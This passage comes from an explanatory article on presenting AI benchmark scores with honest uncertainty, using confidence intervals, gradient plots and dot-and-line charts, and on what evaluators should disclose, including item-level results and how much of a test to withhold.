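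The frequency format alone may not explain the result, because the messages also differed in content. One group saw "72", while the frequency group read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The frequency message included a smaller number and an extra step. The participants were also mostly young and well educated.

Some specialists want to see uncertainty too, although preferences are weaker evidence than behaviour. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a study of AI models for mapping and satellite data, five of ten respondents said that a clear display of where a model is uncertain would most increase their trust in its output, while three chose high benchmark accuracy.

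None of these experiments showed people the difference between two chatbots' benchmark scores and asked which chatbot they would buy. The advice to use ranges and frequencies rests mainly on evidence from official statistics and medicine, with some support from studies of AI systems that do one narrow task. It is still the best advice available, and a company or newspaper could test it cheaply by showing two versions of a summary to different readers.

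### Drawing the uncertainty

Many charts of AI scores have a thin vertical line, called an error bar, through the top of each column. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo explains that AI companies usually extend this line one standard error above and below the score. Such a line has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but people tend to assume that it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is about twice as long.

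Standard-error bars can make one model look clearly better than another even when their 95% intervals overlap. If B had got 179 questions right instead of 174, the bottom of its standard-error bar would be at 88.3%, just above the top of A's at 87.4%, and B would seem to be the clear winner. The 95% intervals would still overlap by more than three points. Arawjo found that companies that draw error bars often don't label them properly. Anthropic, for example, described how it had calculated some bars but did not say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that drew 95% intervals and labelled them clearly, though the lines were almost too faint to see.

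Longer error bars can still mislead readers. Arawjo cites Correll and Gleicher, who found that people think values inside a column are more likely than values just above it, and that error bars with sharp ends encourage all-or-nothing judgements. People made more accurate inferences from gradient plots, in which the colour fades beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo suggests a version for AI scores that becomes fainter at the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

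| Drawing | How A and B would look | What readers may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Columns with one standard error | Lines from 82% to 87% and from 86% to 90% | They take the ends as firm limits |
| Columns with 95% intervals | Lines from 80% to 90% and from 83% to 92% | They take any overlap as proof of a tie |
| Gradient plot | The same intervals, with faded ends | They can't read exact limits |
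| Dot and line for B's lead | A dot at 3 points on a line from −1 to 7 | They can't see how well either model did |
| Two icon arrays | 85 and 88 coloured figures out of 100 | They see no uncertainty |

The dot and line seems best for a decision between two models, because readers can see directly that the line crosses zero, which means the test hasn't shown which model is better. The scores themselves can go in the caption.

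The vertical axis can mislead as much as the error bars. If it starts at zero, B's column is 1.04 times as tall as A's. If it starts at 80%, B's column is 1.6 times as tall, and at 84%, it is 4.6 times as tall. Readers compare columns by height, so columns should start at zero. A designer who needs to zoom in can use dots, which readers judge by position, but should state where the axis begins.

### What a full report should disclose

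Readers can check a short summary only if someone publishes the details it leaves out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute set out a minimum in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, the international network of government evaluators. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. If another model graded the answers, the report should include that model's version and prompt, and how many of its marks people checked. The date and place of the questions also matter because the right answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" depends on when it is asked, and other answers depend on where. The guidance also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report, and illustrates the need with two models that score 83 and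 87 out of 100.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives benchmark creators a checklist of 46 criteria, drawn from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Several would directly help someone writing up a score. For example, benchmark creators should explain how people should and shouldn't interpret the score, and give the scores that people and random guessing would achieve.

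At least two researchers assessed each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. They regard an average of 10 as reasonably good. GPQA got 11.0 and MMLU got 5.5, the lowest score, yet companies quoted both benchmarks in product announcements without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24, the benchmark's developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the published results.

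A good BetterBench score is a sign of careful documentation, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark measures what its name suggests, because Reuel and colleagues left construct validity to specialists in each subject. They also gave every criterion equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical significance. The assessment dates from 2024, and some benchmark developers may have fixed the gaps since.

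### Publishing the result for each question

Even a well-documented total score can omit what a particular reader needs to know. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also describe an AI that was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening but missed some cancers that all six had found. They recommend breaking scores down by any feature that might affect performance, and publishing the result for every item so others can try different breakdowns. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported results in full.

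Breaking the scores down by subject might change the advice to the laboratory. Suppose A got 36 of 40 biology questions right and B got 34, while B was ahead in chemistry and physics. A biology laboratory would have no reason to favour B and little reason to favour A, since a difference of two questions out of 40 could easily be luck. Burnell and colleagues warn about this problem with small subsets of questions and suggest choosing the important features in advance.

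In April 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposed making it standard to publish results for individual test items. Its researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. They analyzed a test of basic deduction in which a model reads, for example, that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then has to say what Emily fears. The questions fell into groups according to their answers. All 240 with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, which can't be seen from the total score.

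Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because developers may train on them or use them to generate thousands of similar ones. The Canadian guidance therefore says that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. It also recommends withholding dangerous content and methods for defeating a model's safeguards, but sharing them with trusted bodies such as government institutes. The 2026 proposal, however, argues that developers can filter test questions out of their training data more easily if they know what the questions are, and that outsiders need the data to investigate suspected cheating. It accepts private test sets, access for verified researchers and a delay before release. It also argues that the extra work is modest, because evaluators already have the responses.

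The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the company could publish the marks without the questions. A table of 198 numbered rows could show whether A and B got each question right. Readers could use it to calculate the range for B's lead, but not to train a model on the questions. Checking the answer key or finding a pattern like the one with the animals would still require the questions, which an independent auditor could examine in private. If the questions are already public, as with many older benchmarks, withholding the responses protects much less.

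A manager with five minutes may learn less from a summary with 20 caveats than from one with two, because they can't tell which of the 20 matter. The Canadian guidance recommends disclosure in layers, with different amounts of detail for different audiences. A writer can choose what goes in the top layer by asking whether each fact could reverse the decision. The small gap and the missing planning task could each reverse the laboratory's decision. The temperature setting belongs in the full report, unless changing it puts A ahead.
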